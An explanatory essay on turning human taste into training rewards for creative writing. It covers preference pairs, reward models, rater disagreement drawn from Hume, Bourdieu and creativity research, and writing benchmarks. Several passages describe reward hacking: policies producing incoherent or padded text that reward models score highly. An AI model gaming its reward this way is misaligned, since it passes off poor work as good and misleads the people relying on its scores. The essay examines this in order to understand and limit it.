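# Training AI on human judgement of taste: reward signals for creative writing and copywriting, and how they are gamed

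## How does human judgement become a training reward?

Companies first train a language model to continue text, using a very large collection of it, and then to follow instructions, using examples that people have written. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The model in training, seen as a rule for producing outputs, is called the *policy*. A short story, a joke or an advertisement has no answer key, so the reward has to come, directly or indirectly, from people's judgement of the work.

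Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks for a single line of copy for her window, and the policy produces two:

> Never look for parking again.
>
> Good bikes, honestly mended.

If she had asked for 17 × 24 instead, a short program could have compared the output with 408. If she had asked for code that sorts a list, a program could have run it on a few lists and compared the results with the correct ones, which programmers call a unit test. Both checks yield a *verifiable reward*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, defines such a reward as one where the verdict comes from a program rather than a person or a second neural network. A program can also count the words in the window copy and check the spelling, but both lines pass, so these checks don't answer her original question.

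The contrast is not absolute, because checkers can also reject right answers and accept wrong ones, a problem that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to correct for in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Some checkers are themselves models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, found that training with such a checker on science and mathematics questions gave results 2.0% better on average than training with a rule-based one. Still, someone who doubts the checker on 17 × 24 can do the multiplication, while the only way to test a verdict on the window copy is to ask more people.

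### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots. It was meant for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, and about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to large language models, for tasks "defined only by human judgment". The method is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

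A policy samples its outputs from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different lines on different tries. A judge then picks one of two such lines, and the record of that choice is a *preference pair*.

Ziegler and colleagues had raters give marks out of ten in an earlier version, but gave this up. Marks seem to carry more information than choices between outputs, but two good raters could agree on the order of the outputs and still use the scale differently, and the marks drifted during training as raters got used to the policy's changing output. Choices avoid this drift because they don't use a scale. They are also cheap to collect in bulk, because raters can rank several outputs at once. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors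 rank between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

People are nevertheless far too slow to judge everything. In Ziegler and colleagues' runs the policy went through two million outputs, while people supplied at most 60,000 judgements. So developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict from the recorded pairs which output a judge would pick. It is typically a language model whose final layer now produces a single number, a score, for any output. To turn two scores into a prediction, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

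P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. Suppose the parking line scores 1.2 and the mending line 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.449, and 1 / 1.449 is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a judge will choose the parking line 69 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives one player's chance of beating the other.

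Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the judge picks the parking line, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If she picks the mending line, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the adjustment pulls the two scores closer together. The reward model's purpose is to score lines that nobody has judged, which it can do after training on many thousands of pairs.

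The formula rests on several assumptions. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary (Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their contractors scored 0 on average). Every output is placed on a single scale, so the formula cannot represent a public that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats a 69–31 split the same way whether it comes from two groups with settled, opposite tastes or from people who can hardly tell the lines apart. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which lowers the prediction for the parking line from 0.69 to 0.67.

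Developers can now use the scores to train the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on training its reasoning model, describes a widely used procedure. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and training compares each output's reward with the group's average. If four window lines score 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, the average is 0.3. Training then makes the first two lines more likely, especially the first, and the other two less likely.

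Left at that, the policy would wander off to wherever the scores are highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the quantity that training raises becomes

R = r − β · ln(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability that the policy now gives to the output, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how much the difference costs. With β at 0.1, if training has made the parking line 20 times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.3, and the line's reward drops from 1.2 to 0.9.

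A small β can turn a modest majority among the judges into something close to a rule, even if nobody makes a mistake. In the formula Ziegler and colleagues give for the optimal policy under the penalised reward, each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Suppose the two window lines are equally likely at the start. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the parking line 69 times for every 31 times it writes the mending line, the same split as among the judges. With β at 0.1, a value Ziegler and colleagues used for one of their tasks, the odds are exp(8), or nearly 3,000 to one, in favour of the parking line.

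Dropping the penalty for moving away from the starting model altogether is worse. Ziegler and colleagues did so in a test where the policy continued passages from novels and a program trained on product reviews rewarded cheerfulness. The policy produced cheerful but incoherent text, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly". When human judges rated style alone, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

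Direct preference optimisation is a popular shortcut. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as dropping the separate reward model and training the policy directly on preference pairs. This saves a good deal of engineering work, but the policy depends just as much on whoever made the choices.

Judges like the results of this training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 without this training, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred the trained one 85% of the time. Over half of the requests in the data were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, tasks that generally have no answer key.

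### What each kind of judge records

The arithmetic above is the same whoever does the judging, but the meaning of the resulting number depends on who the judges were and what they were asked.

A paid rater follows written instructions to choose among answers to someone else's request. The rater who compares the two window lines, for example, has never seen the shop. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors, who had not written the prompts, could misread what the users wanted.

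An expert's choice reflects trained judgement, such as a copywriter's knowledge of which jokes about parking every other shop has already used. Developers can train a reward model on such choices, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues did for counselling conversations in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), using annotations from clinical psychologists. A high score then predicts that a psychologist would approve of the reply, though the patient might not. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues for using experts because a reward can be no better than its raters, and non-experts' preferences cannot certify expert quality. However, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, lists cost and slowness among the persistent drawbacks of human evaluation, and experts are the most expensive raters.

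A thumbs-up comes from the person who wanted the line, but it shows only that she was pleased enough to press a button. She has usually seen just one answer, with nothing to compare it to, and users who press neither thumbs-up nor thumbs-down leave no record. A public vote, such as the tally under a story on a website, adds up readers' approval, so the total depends partly on how many people saw the story. A click on an advertisement shows that someone wanted to see what it linked to, and advertisers track the *click-through rate*, the share of people shown the advertisement who click on it.

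Developers can also use an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Its verdict is at best a good guess at how a person would react. To build the helpfulness reward for R1, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept the 66,000 pairs on which the averaged verdict was clear. A training set described as "preference" data may therefore contain no human preferences.

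### From quality to the score

Between the quality of a line and the number that training raises there are several steps, and it is worth keeping them apart:

quality → considered judgement → reaction → predicted reaction

The shop owner wants quality. A *considered judgement* is what a person concludes after time, attention and relevant knowledge. The owner might reach one, for example, after having the line in her window for a week and discussing it with a friend who writes copy. A *reaction* is what a person says or does on first seeing the work, and most raters' choices, thumbs, votes and clicks are reactions. The reward model's score is a *predicted reaction*. Philosophers have long disputed whether quality is anything more than what considered judgement would settle on, but that question can stay open here because considered judgement is the best evidence of quality we have.

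The process of turning human judgement into a reward can fail in three places. First, the reward model can wrongly predict what raters would prefer. A model fitted to raters who liked the parking line might give an even higher score to "Never park, never look, never again", which no rater would choose.

The raters' first reaction can also be wrong. Raters like the parking line at first sight, but a week later the owner notices that the line would suit any bicycle shop in the country and doesn't mention the repairs she makes her living from. The reward model may have predicted the raters perfectly, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not fix this failure, though it would help with the first.

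People's judgements can also change over time, which is called *preference drift*. Two years on, several shops in the street have a line that begins with "Never", and people who once found hers fresh now find it stale. The prediction was right and the judgement was sound at the time. Preference drift can happen whether or not the models that write the lines contribute to it.

Training searches an enormous space of possible outputs for ones with high scores, and an output can score high because it is good or because the score is wrong. Small errors that would do little harm if the score were used only to choose between two finished lines can therefore do more harm in training. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the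 reward "at best a proxy objective". A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one wants.

### Karpathy's objection and what came after

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, argued in a post titled *RLHF is just barely RL* that human feedback is a weak substitute for a real objective. He compared it with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players. AlphaGo was trained to win, and the rules of Go determine who wins. If DeepMind had used RLHF instead, it would have shown people pairs of board positions, asked which they preferred, collected perhaps 100,000 answers, fitted a reward model to this "vibe check" and trained against it. Karpathy thought this would have led nowhere interesting, for two reasons. The positions people prefer are not always the ones that lead to a win.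 Worse, training would soon find bad positions, unlike any that people had judged, that the reward model happened to score very highly. In language models, he wrote, the same fault produces answers like "The the the the the the", and developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

The two reasons do not apply equally to taste. Jokes are meant to amuse people, so people's amusement is much closer to the purpose of a joke than liking a Go position, which is a guess about who will win, is to the purpose of the game. The first reason is therefore somewhat weaker for taste, and how much weaker depends on how far quick reactions differ from considered judgement. The second applies in full because it concerns the reward model, regardless of the task.

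Karpathy granted that RLHF was useful on balance. He pointed out that most people struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick a good one from a handful. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same advantage in 2017. But Karpathy had yet to see a convincing case of reinforcement learning against actual rewards, at scale, in an open domain. He asked how one would give an objective reward for telling a joke.

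Progress followed on tasks where that question has an easy answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. DeepSeek then trained a first version of R1 on rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward without improving the work. The finished R1 did train on preferences for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because longer training on preferences risked reward hacking.

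In a December 2025 year-end review, excerpted by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy described training on verifiable rewards as the new major stage of building a language model. A month earlier, in *Verifiability*, he had put creative work among the tasks that lag behind mathematics and code. He offered no measurements, so this is an informed impression, but it fits how developers now divide the work. Baldo and colleagues describe answer checks and unit tests as the standard, with preference models and LLM judges covering what a program cannot verify. Step 3.5 Flash was trained with a similar split, using verifiers for mathematics, logic and code and a *generative reward model* for tasks without a verifier, which would include a request for a line of window copy. The generative reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference and gives its verdict in text.

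## How far do people agree about what is good?

A reward model learns from people's choices. If one rater picks the parking line for the bicycle shop's window and another picks the mending line, the developer has two contradictory records and no way to calculate which rater was right. One rater may have been careless or may know less about advertising, or the two may just like different things. These cases call for different remedies, so it helps to ask what could make a judgement of taste right before counting how often people disagree.

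### Hume's critics and Bourdieu's classes

The best-known answer is in David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), which argues that people do treat some judgements of taste as mistaken when the difference in quality is large. Nobody takes seriously a person who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet, equal to Milton. In such cases people drop a view that Hume thought had common sense on its side, that nobody's liking can be mistaken because liking is a feeling and a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself.

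Hume's answer was to treat liking as an effect. Some qualities in a work tend to please people, but whether they do depends on the person's state and the circumstances. A man with a fever, for example, cannot judge flavours. Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

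Hume thought a good critic notices small differences (he called this delicacy), has practice in the art, has compared many works, is free of prejudice and has good sense. He took the joint verdict of such critics as the standard of taste. He thought they were rare, and that even they needed to read a work more than once, because "a flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first reading. Some florid writing pleases at once but soon palls, so a first reaction can differ from a considered judgement.

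Hume's account is circular if these critics are the people who admire the best works and the best works are the ones they admire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, more recent commentators tend to see a regress instead. One can identify critics by Hume's five qualities, but it again takes taste to judge whether a critic's responses are delicate enough or her comparisons the right ones. Hume held that these are questions of fact, to be argued with evidence like any others. That works fairly well for practice and prejudice, since a developer can find out how much poetry a rater has read. It works less well for delicacy, because most disputes about prose can't be settled by independent evidence like the key at the bottom of the cask in Hume's story.

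One of Hume's own examples also slightly weakens his case. He thought that ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison was like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife, but few critics would agree now.

In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) reported surveys in which preferences in literature, painting and music were closely related to people's education and less closely to their social origin. He explained this by comparing a work of art to a message in code. People learn the code at school or at home, and those who learn it early forget that they did and experience their taste as a natural gift. Taste therefore marks a person's social position or, in his words, "classifies the classifier". On this view, Hume's practised critics are people with a certain upbringing, and their joint verdict reflects what such people have learned to admire. A reward model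 trained on copywriters' choices would likewise learn the habits of a profession, one trained on contractors' choices would learn those of another group, and neither would be closer to measuring quality.

The main objection to Bourdieu concerns his evidence. *Anatomie du goût*, an earlier statement of the theory, drew on a questionnaire with 1,217 respondents, among other sources. Chan and Goldthorpe, in *Social status and cultural consumption*, point out that most of the data behind *Distinction* came from 1960s surveys that did not sample any well-defined population and had far too many Parisians and people of high standing. Later research in several countries broadly supports a different pattern, in which people of higher standing consume at least as much popular culture as everyone else and differ mainly in also consuming high culture. Sociologists call them omnivores. This research corrects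 Bourdieu's account but does not overturn it, because it still shows that taste varies with social position.

His argument also has a gap, because no survey of where tastes come from can settle whether they respond to anything worth admiring. Education predicts who can follow a mathematical proof, for example, but nobody concludes that proofs are only markers of class.

The word "taste" is now in dispute in the AI industry too. Celine Nguyen's 2026 essay *Why We Like Things* describes how executives came to name taste as the skill that will keep its value once models can produce the work. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued that when anyone can make anything, what matters is what you choose to make. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that this emphasis on taste was mostly anxiety about deskilling, and that language models already incorporate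 judgements of taste, from literary criticism to people's ratings of their answers. He is right about the ratings, which preference training uses, but whether a model trained on them therefore has taste depends partly on what the word means. Venkatesh Rao's *The Taste Essay*, for instance, reserves it for aesthetic choices that someone does not want you to make, which a system trained to please raters would seldom produce.

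Nguyen finds Bourdieu's account "oppressively jaded" because it hides the personal side of taste. She prefers Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, in which someone who calls a thing beautiful has imagined how others would respond and is trying to win their agreement, though no proof can make them agree.

Preference pairs record a rater's first choice, but not whether discussion would change it. She might choose the parking line and then change her mind when a colleague tells her that every other shop jokes about parking. Hume noticed that many people with a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out to them. Developers measure agreement among raters who work alone, before any discussion, so their results may understate how much agreement is possible.

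### How closely expert judges agree

Psychologists who study creativity have no answer key either. In 1982 Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, in which judges who know the field work alone to rate a set of works for creativity, using their own sense of what is creative instead of a list of criteria. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that the judges need not know why a work is creative, because their agreement is itself the basis of the assessment. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, call the technique a "gold standard" in creativity research but note that its reliability depends on choices of procedure.

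Agreement within expert panels looks high. Researchers report it as a reliability, a number, typically between 0 and 1, that estimates how well a panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same kind and size. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) reports that the reliability of expert panels typically exceeds 0.70 and often reaches the 0.90s.

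These figures describe the panel, however, and single judges agree much less. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so reliability rises with the number of judges, following the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the ratings of any two. If r is only 0.3, a panel of ten has a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. A panel can therefore be reliable even though any two of its members often disagree.

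Different kinds of experts also disagree with one another. In Amabile's first validation study, as Kaufman and colleagues recount it, artists, art teachers and psychologists judged collages by 22 girls aged 7 to 11. The artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' but at only 0.44 with the psychologists'. The psychologists knew about children but not about art, so they may have been judging something else.

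Judges can also disagree with themselves, which a study cannot detect if it asks for each rating only once. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested this between 2005 and 2008. Each year, 65 to 70 expert judges took the test in panels of four, and each panel received a flight of 30 wines that included three glasses from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% at times scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

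Wine may be an unusually hard test of judgement, because thirty wines in a row would tire anyone's palate, whereas a reader can go back to a sentence. But a rater working through a long queue of comparisons may be more like these judges than like Hume's critic, who rereads the work and thinks about it. If the finding about dislikes holds for prose, human judgement would also be a better guide to what a policy should avoid than to what it should aim for.

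### Where experts and other readers part

Experts are expensive, so it would help if non-experts could replace them as raters. Kaufman and colleagues tested this by giving 205 university students ten minutes each to write a science-fiction haiku. They then asked ten published poets and 106 other students to rate the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. The raters worked alone and had no set criteria.

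The students' panel had a higher reliability than the poets' panel (0.94 against 0.83), but only because it was larger. When Kaufman and colleagues adjusted both figures to a panel of ten, reliability was 0.80 for the poets and 0.58 for the students. By the Spearman–Brown formula, those adjusted figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between two poets' ratings and about 0.12 between two students' ratings.

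The students' average ratings correlated with the poets' at only 0.22. Inconsistency among the students does not explain this, because the average of all 106 was very stable, and correcting for the unreliability of both panels raises the correlation only to about 0.24. The students shared a taste that was weak in individual ratings but clear in the average, and it had little to do with the poets' taste. Asking another thousand students would have measured that shared taste more precisely without bringing it any closer to the poets' view. The same applies when a developer buys more ratings from the same pool of people.

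None of this proves that the poets were right. Kaufman and colleagues assume Hume's answer, that experts are the final judges of creativity in their field. All ten poets had answered a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop, so part of their agreement may be shared schooling, as Bourdieu might have pointed out. The students were rating some 200 haiku for course credit and may not have given each one much thought. They also gave higher marks than the poets, 4.47 on average against 3.09, but I would not rely on that comparison because the paper lists one poem's student average as 6.88 on a scale that stopped at 6.

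In an earlier study that Kaufman and colleagues cite, gifted high-school students with a strong interest in creative writing agreed well with one another, and their ratings correlated significantly with those of experts. This suggests that the gap might narrow with practice, as Hume would say, or as people learn the cultural code, as Bourdieu would.

Differences between readers matter in practice when AI-written work is judged. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery gave 1,634 people poems by well-known English-language poets mixed with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. The participants, who were not poetry experts, identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems more favourably on qualities such as rhythm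 and beauty, though telling readers that a poem came from an AI lowered its ratings. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. If so, the ratings reflect the kind of first reactions that Hume distrusted, and a reward based on them would favour poems that readers can fully grasp in one reading.

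*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of expert and lay readers. Writers with graduate training in creative writing and several leading models of the time wrote short passages in the style of award-winning authors, and readers compared them blind. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers were divided. The experts' odds of choosing the AI passage for writing quality were 0.13 times those of choosing the human one. When ChatGPT was further trained on each author's complete works, that figure rose to 1.87, and lay readers also shifted towards the AI passages.

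Prejudice against machines alone cannot explain the experts' judgements, because they did not know which passages a machine had written, and their preference reversed when the passages changed. They seem to have been reacting to features of the prompted prose that bothered lay readers much less. How far the two groups disagree therefore depends on the work they are judging, and a policy that has learned to please lay readers may still have faults that only experts mind.

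### What happens when people see each other's choices

All these judges worked alone, which the public seldom does. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the effect of seeing other people's choices in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), usually known as the Music Lab experiment. They set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters split the rest at random into eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

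Different songs won in different worlds, so downloads did not simply reflect quality. When visitors could see the download counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality, measured by the choices of visitors who saw no counts, still had some influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

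A vote total on a story website is the outcome of one such world, so a reward model trained on these totals learns partly what readers like and partly which stories happened to get early votes. The visitors in the experiment converged without hearing any reasons, which complicates Arendt's picture of people winning each other's agreement. Agreement among people who can see each other's choices is therefore weak evidence of quality unless they have also exchanged arguments.

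### What disagreement does to a reward

Disagreement limits how well any reward model can do. Suppose that for each pair of outputs there is a majority view, and that each rater independently matches it with probability q. Two raters agree when both match the majority view or both go against it, so they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If raters agree 70% of the time, solving for q gives (1 + √0.4) / 2, or about 0.82. Even a perfect reward model, which always predicted the majority view, would match a single rater's vote only about 82% of the time. An agreement rate of 70% is realistic, since Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which puts q at about 0.84. A reward model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters agreed.

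The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge, which makes 82% the most favourable case. If raters are instead unanimous on 40% of pairs and choose at random on the other 60%, they still agree 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), but the best possible model also predicts only 70% of votes. An agreement rate of 70% is therefore compatible with any ceiling between 70% and 82%. A developer needs several votes on each pair to find the actual ceiling.

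Collecting several votes on each pair also helps to recover the majority view. If each rater has a probability q = 0.82 of picking that view, the majority of five raters will match it about 95% of the time. Extra votes cannot help on pairs where people choose at random, because there is no majority view to find. Extra votes from the students would not have produced the poets' view of the haiku either.

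### A divided audience

Disagreement can also come from two groups with different but consistent tastes, as well as from noise around a single view. For example, a magazine might have 100 readers, of whom 60 always prefer plain prose and 40 always prefer ornate prose. If a developer shows them pairs of equally well-made stories, one plain and one ornate, the plain story wins each vote 60 to 40.

If 60 of 100 readers prefer plain prose and 40 prefer ornate prose, the Bradley–Terry formula scores plain prose higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either kind, and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalised reward writes plain prose exp(0.41/0.1), or nearly 60, times as often as ornate prose. The 40 readers who like ornate prose would then get it less than 2% of the time.

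Always choosing plain prose makes sense if the magazine can print only one story. A plain story pleases 60 of the 100 readers, whereas choosing plain prose 60% of the time and ornate prose 40% of the time would please 52 on average. The same reasoning applies to the bicycle shop, which has room for only one line in its window. But a language model usually writes for one person at a time, and it could please all 100 readers by giving each the style they prefer. The score cannot train the policy to do this, because it depends on the text and not on who is reading. Personalised rewards are meant to fix this, but they have drawbacks.

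The split can also distort what the reward model learns about quality. If the 60 readers prefer plain prose even when it is clumsy, a clumsy plain story will beat a well-written ornate one by 60 votes to 40. A reward model fitted to enough such pairs will score stories higher for being plain, whether or not they are well written.

Hume argued that some disagreements about taste have no solution. If one person prefers concise, energetic writing and another prefers copious, rich writing, no standard can decide between them. He called such differences blameless and distinguished them from disagreements caused by prejudice or lack of practice. When raters disagree, preference pairs do not record which kind of disagreement it is.

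The vote count cannot even establish that there are two groups. If all 100 readers were nearly indifferent and each chose the plain story 60% of the time, the vote would still split about 60 to 40, and two readers picked at random would agree 52% of the time, just as in the divided audience. Asking the same readers again, as Hodgson did with the wine, would distinguish the two cases. Every reader in the divided audience would repeat the earlier choice, but only 52% would in the indifferent one. A developer who records which rater cast each vote can make the same distinction without repeating questions, by looking for raters who consistently choose ornate prose across different pairs.

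## Can a metric or a reward model recognise good writing?

Once a developer has decided whose judgement of the writing should count, they need a program that scores outputs as those people would. These programs range from word counters to language models that write out their reasons. Researchers usually test them on pairs of texts that people have already compared, counting how often the program gives the preferred text the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

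### Overlap, predictability and length

The oldest automatic metrics compare an output with a reference text that a person wrote. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. That makes sense for translation, since two good translations of a sentence usually have many words in common, but two good stories on the same theme may have almost none. Suppose the reference for the bicycle shop's window is "Good bikes, honestly mended". The misprint "Good bikes, honestly ended" shares three of its four words, but "Potholes keep us busy", which is a good line, shares none.

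A language model can also score a text by how well it predicts each word from the words before it. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(word | earlier words))

Here n is the number of words, and a lower perplexity means a more predictable text. Suppose a model gives every word of "Your one-stop shop for all your cycling needs" a probability of one in four, and every word of "Good bikes, honestly mended" a probability of one in a hundred. The perplexities are 4 and 100, so the stock phrase scores better. Low perplexity is a reasonable sign that a sentence is grammatical, but clichés have low perplexity too. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) quotes an expert who objected to a ChatGPT story in which reality hits the heroine like a tidal wave. A reward for predictability would encourage that sort of phrase.

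Length partly predicts which of two stories readers will prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) collected pairs of stories from Reddit and found that the story with more votes was also the longer one in 65.25% of them. A program that only counted words would have picked the winner that often, but it would also rank a slogan padded with repetition above a shorter, better one. Reward models can learn the same bias from their training data. In the same study, a model trained on pairs in which the longer story usually won strongly favoured the longer story in most cases.

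### Predicting votes

LitBench uses readers' votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts. Raw vote totals are a poor measure of quality because they depend partly on how many people saw each story.

Fein and colleagues therefore dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and compared only stories that answered the same prompt. The winner had to lead by a clear margin and have been posted later, so that a head start could not explain its lead. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. The precautions mattered. A small reward model trained without the rule on posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs, although it had many times more data.

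The best general-purpose judge in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the story with more votes 73% of the time, and GPT-4.1 chose it 70% of the time. Small open models scored 56–60% when used as judges without further training. After training on the LitBench pairs, models of about the same size reached 78%, higher than the much larger general-purpose models.

We can't easily judge how good 78% is, because nobody knows how often a second crowd of Reddit readers would have picked the same winner. The Music Lab experiment suggests that a rerun would reverse some of the results. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to find out what voters preferred. The winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, and many of the losers were dry or confusing. In one pair, the prompt asked for a twist in 50 words. The winner describes a singer who bows to thunderous applause and then starts washing her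 hair, a joke that works at once but gains little from a second reading.

So an upvote is a reaction rather than a considered judgement. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on social dynamics and the writer's reputation. An earlier preprint of the study, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), adds that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that the benchmark reflects their consensus.

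The most informative part of the study for anyone who wants to train a policy is a check on new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model picked out the best and the worst for each prompt. They then showed these pairs to 46 paid readers in Britain and the United States. The readers chose the reward model's favourite 56.4% of the time. (The preprint gives 57% against 41%, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.)

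Fein and colleagues regard this as confirmation that the reward model works on new material, but the confirmation is weak, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be much easier to tell apart than an ordinary pair. The 64 stories may have been so alike that readers had little preference, or scores learned from human stories may mean less for machine-written text. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would be a problem for training, where a reward model compares only a policy's own outputs.

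### Fourteen questions about a story

Expert judgement is the other obvious standard, and Chakrabarty and colleagues made an early attempt to base a test on it. They asked eight people with a background in creative writing to propose criteria for short fiction, and turned the answers into 14 yes-or-no questions on qualities such as the ending, the pacing and the originality of the ideas. Ten other experts then applied the questions to 48 stories, with three experts assessing each story. Twelve of the stories came from the *New Yorker*, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from the same plots.

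The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the models' pass rates ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 30% for Claude. The experts agreed only moderately on single questions (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their total scores for each story correlated at 0.69. That correlation probably makes the test look more reliable than it is, because the sample mixed magazine fiction with AI writing from 2023. Experts who could tell the two apart would have agreed on most of the ranking even if they agreed on little else.

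Having an expert assess one story took half an hour and cost $20, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also had the three language models answer the questions. The models' answers matched the experts' majority verdicts barely more often than expected by chance.

Those models are now very old, and newer judges do better on several tests, though they can still underrate expert human prose. But a model trained on one group's taste may not predict another's. When Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on 144 pairs drawn from the *Art or Artifice?* stories, it picked the experts' choice in 68, or 47.2%. It also scored within four percentage points of chance on three of the four other benchmarks in the same collection. The students and poets who rated the haiku differed in taste too.

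### WritingPreferenceBench

A reward model can do well on many preference tests by spotting mistakes. If one text is ungrammatical or ignores the request, almost everyone will prefer the other, whatever their taste. Reward models had reached 95% on RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which is designed to test reward models on pairs of texts where neither has an obvious fault.

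The benchmark has 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, and covers 51 kinds of writing, including poems, slogans and marketing emails. Two creative writing instructors outlined the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them, and the instructors checked the results. Twenty language models then wrote five texts for each request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the request.

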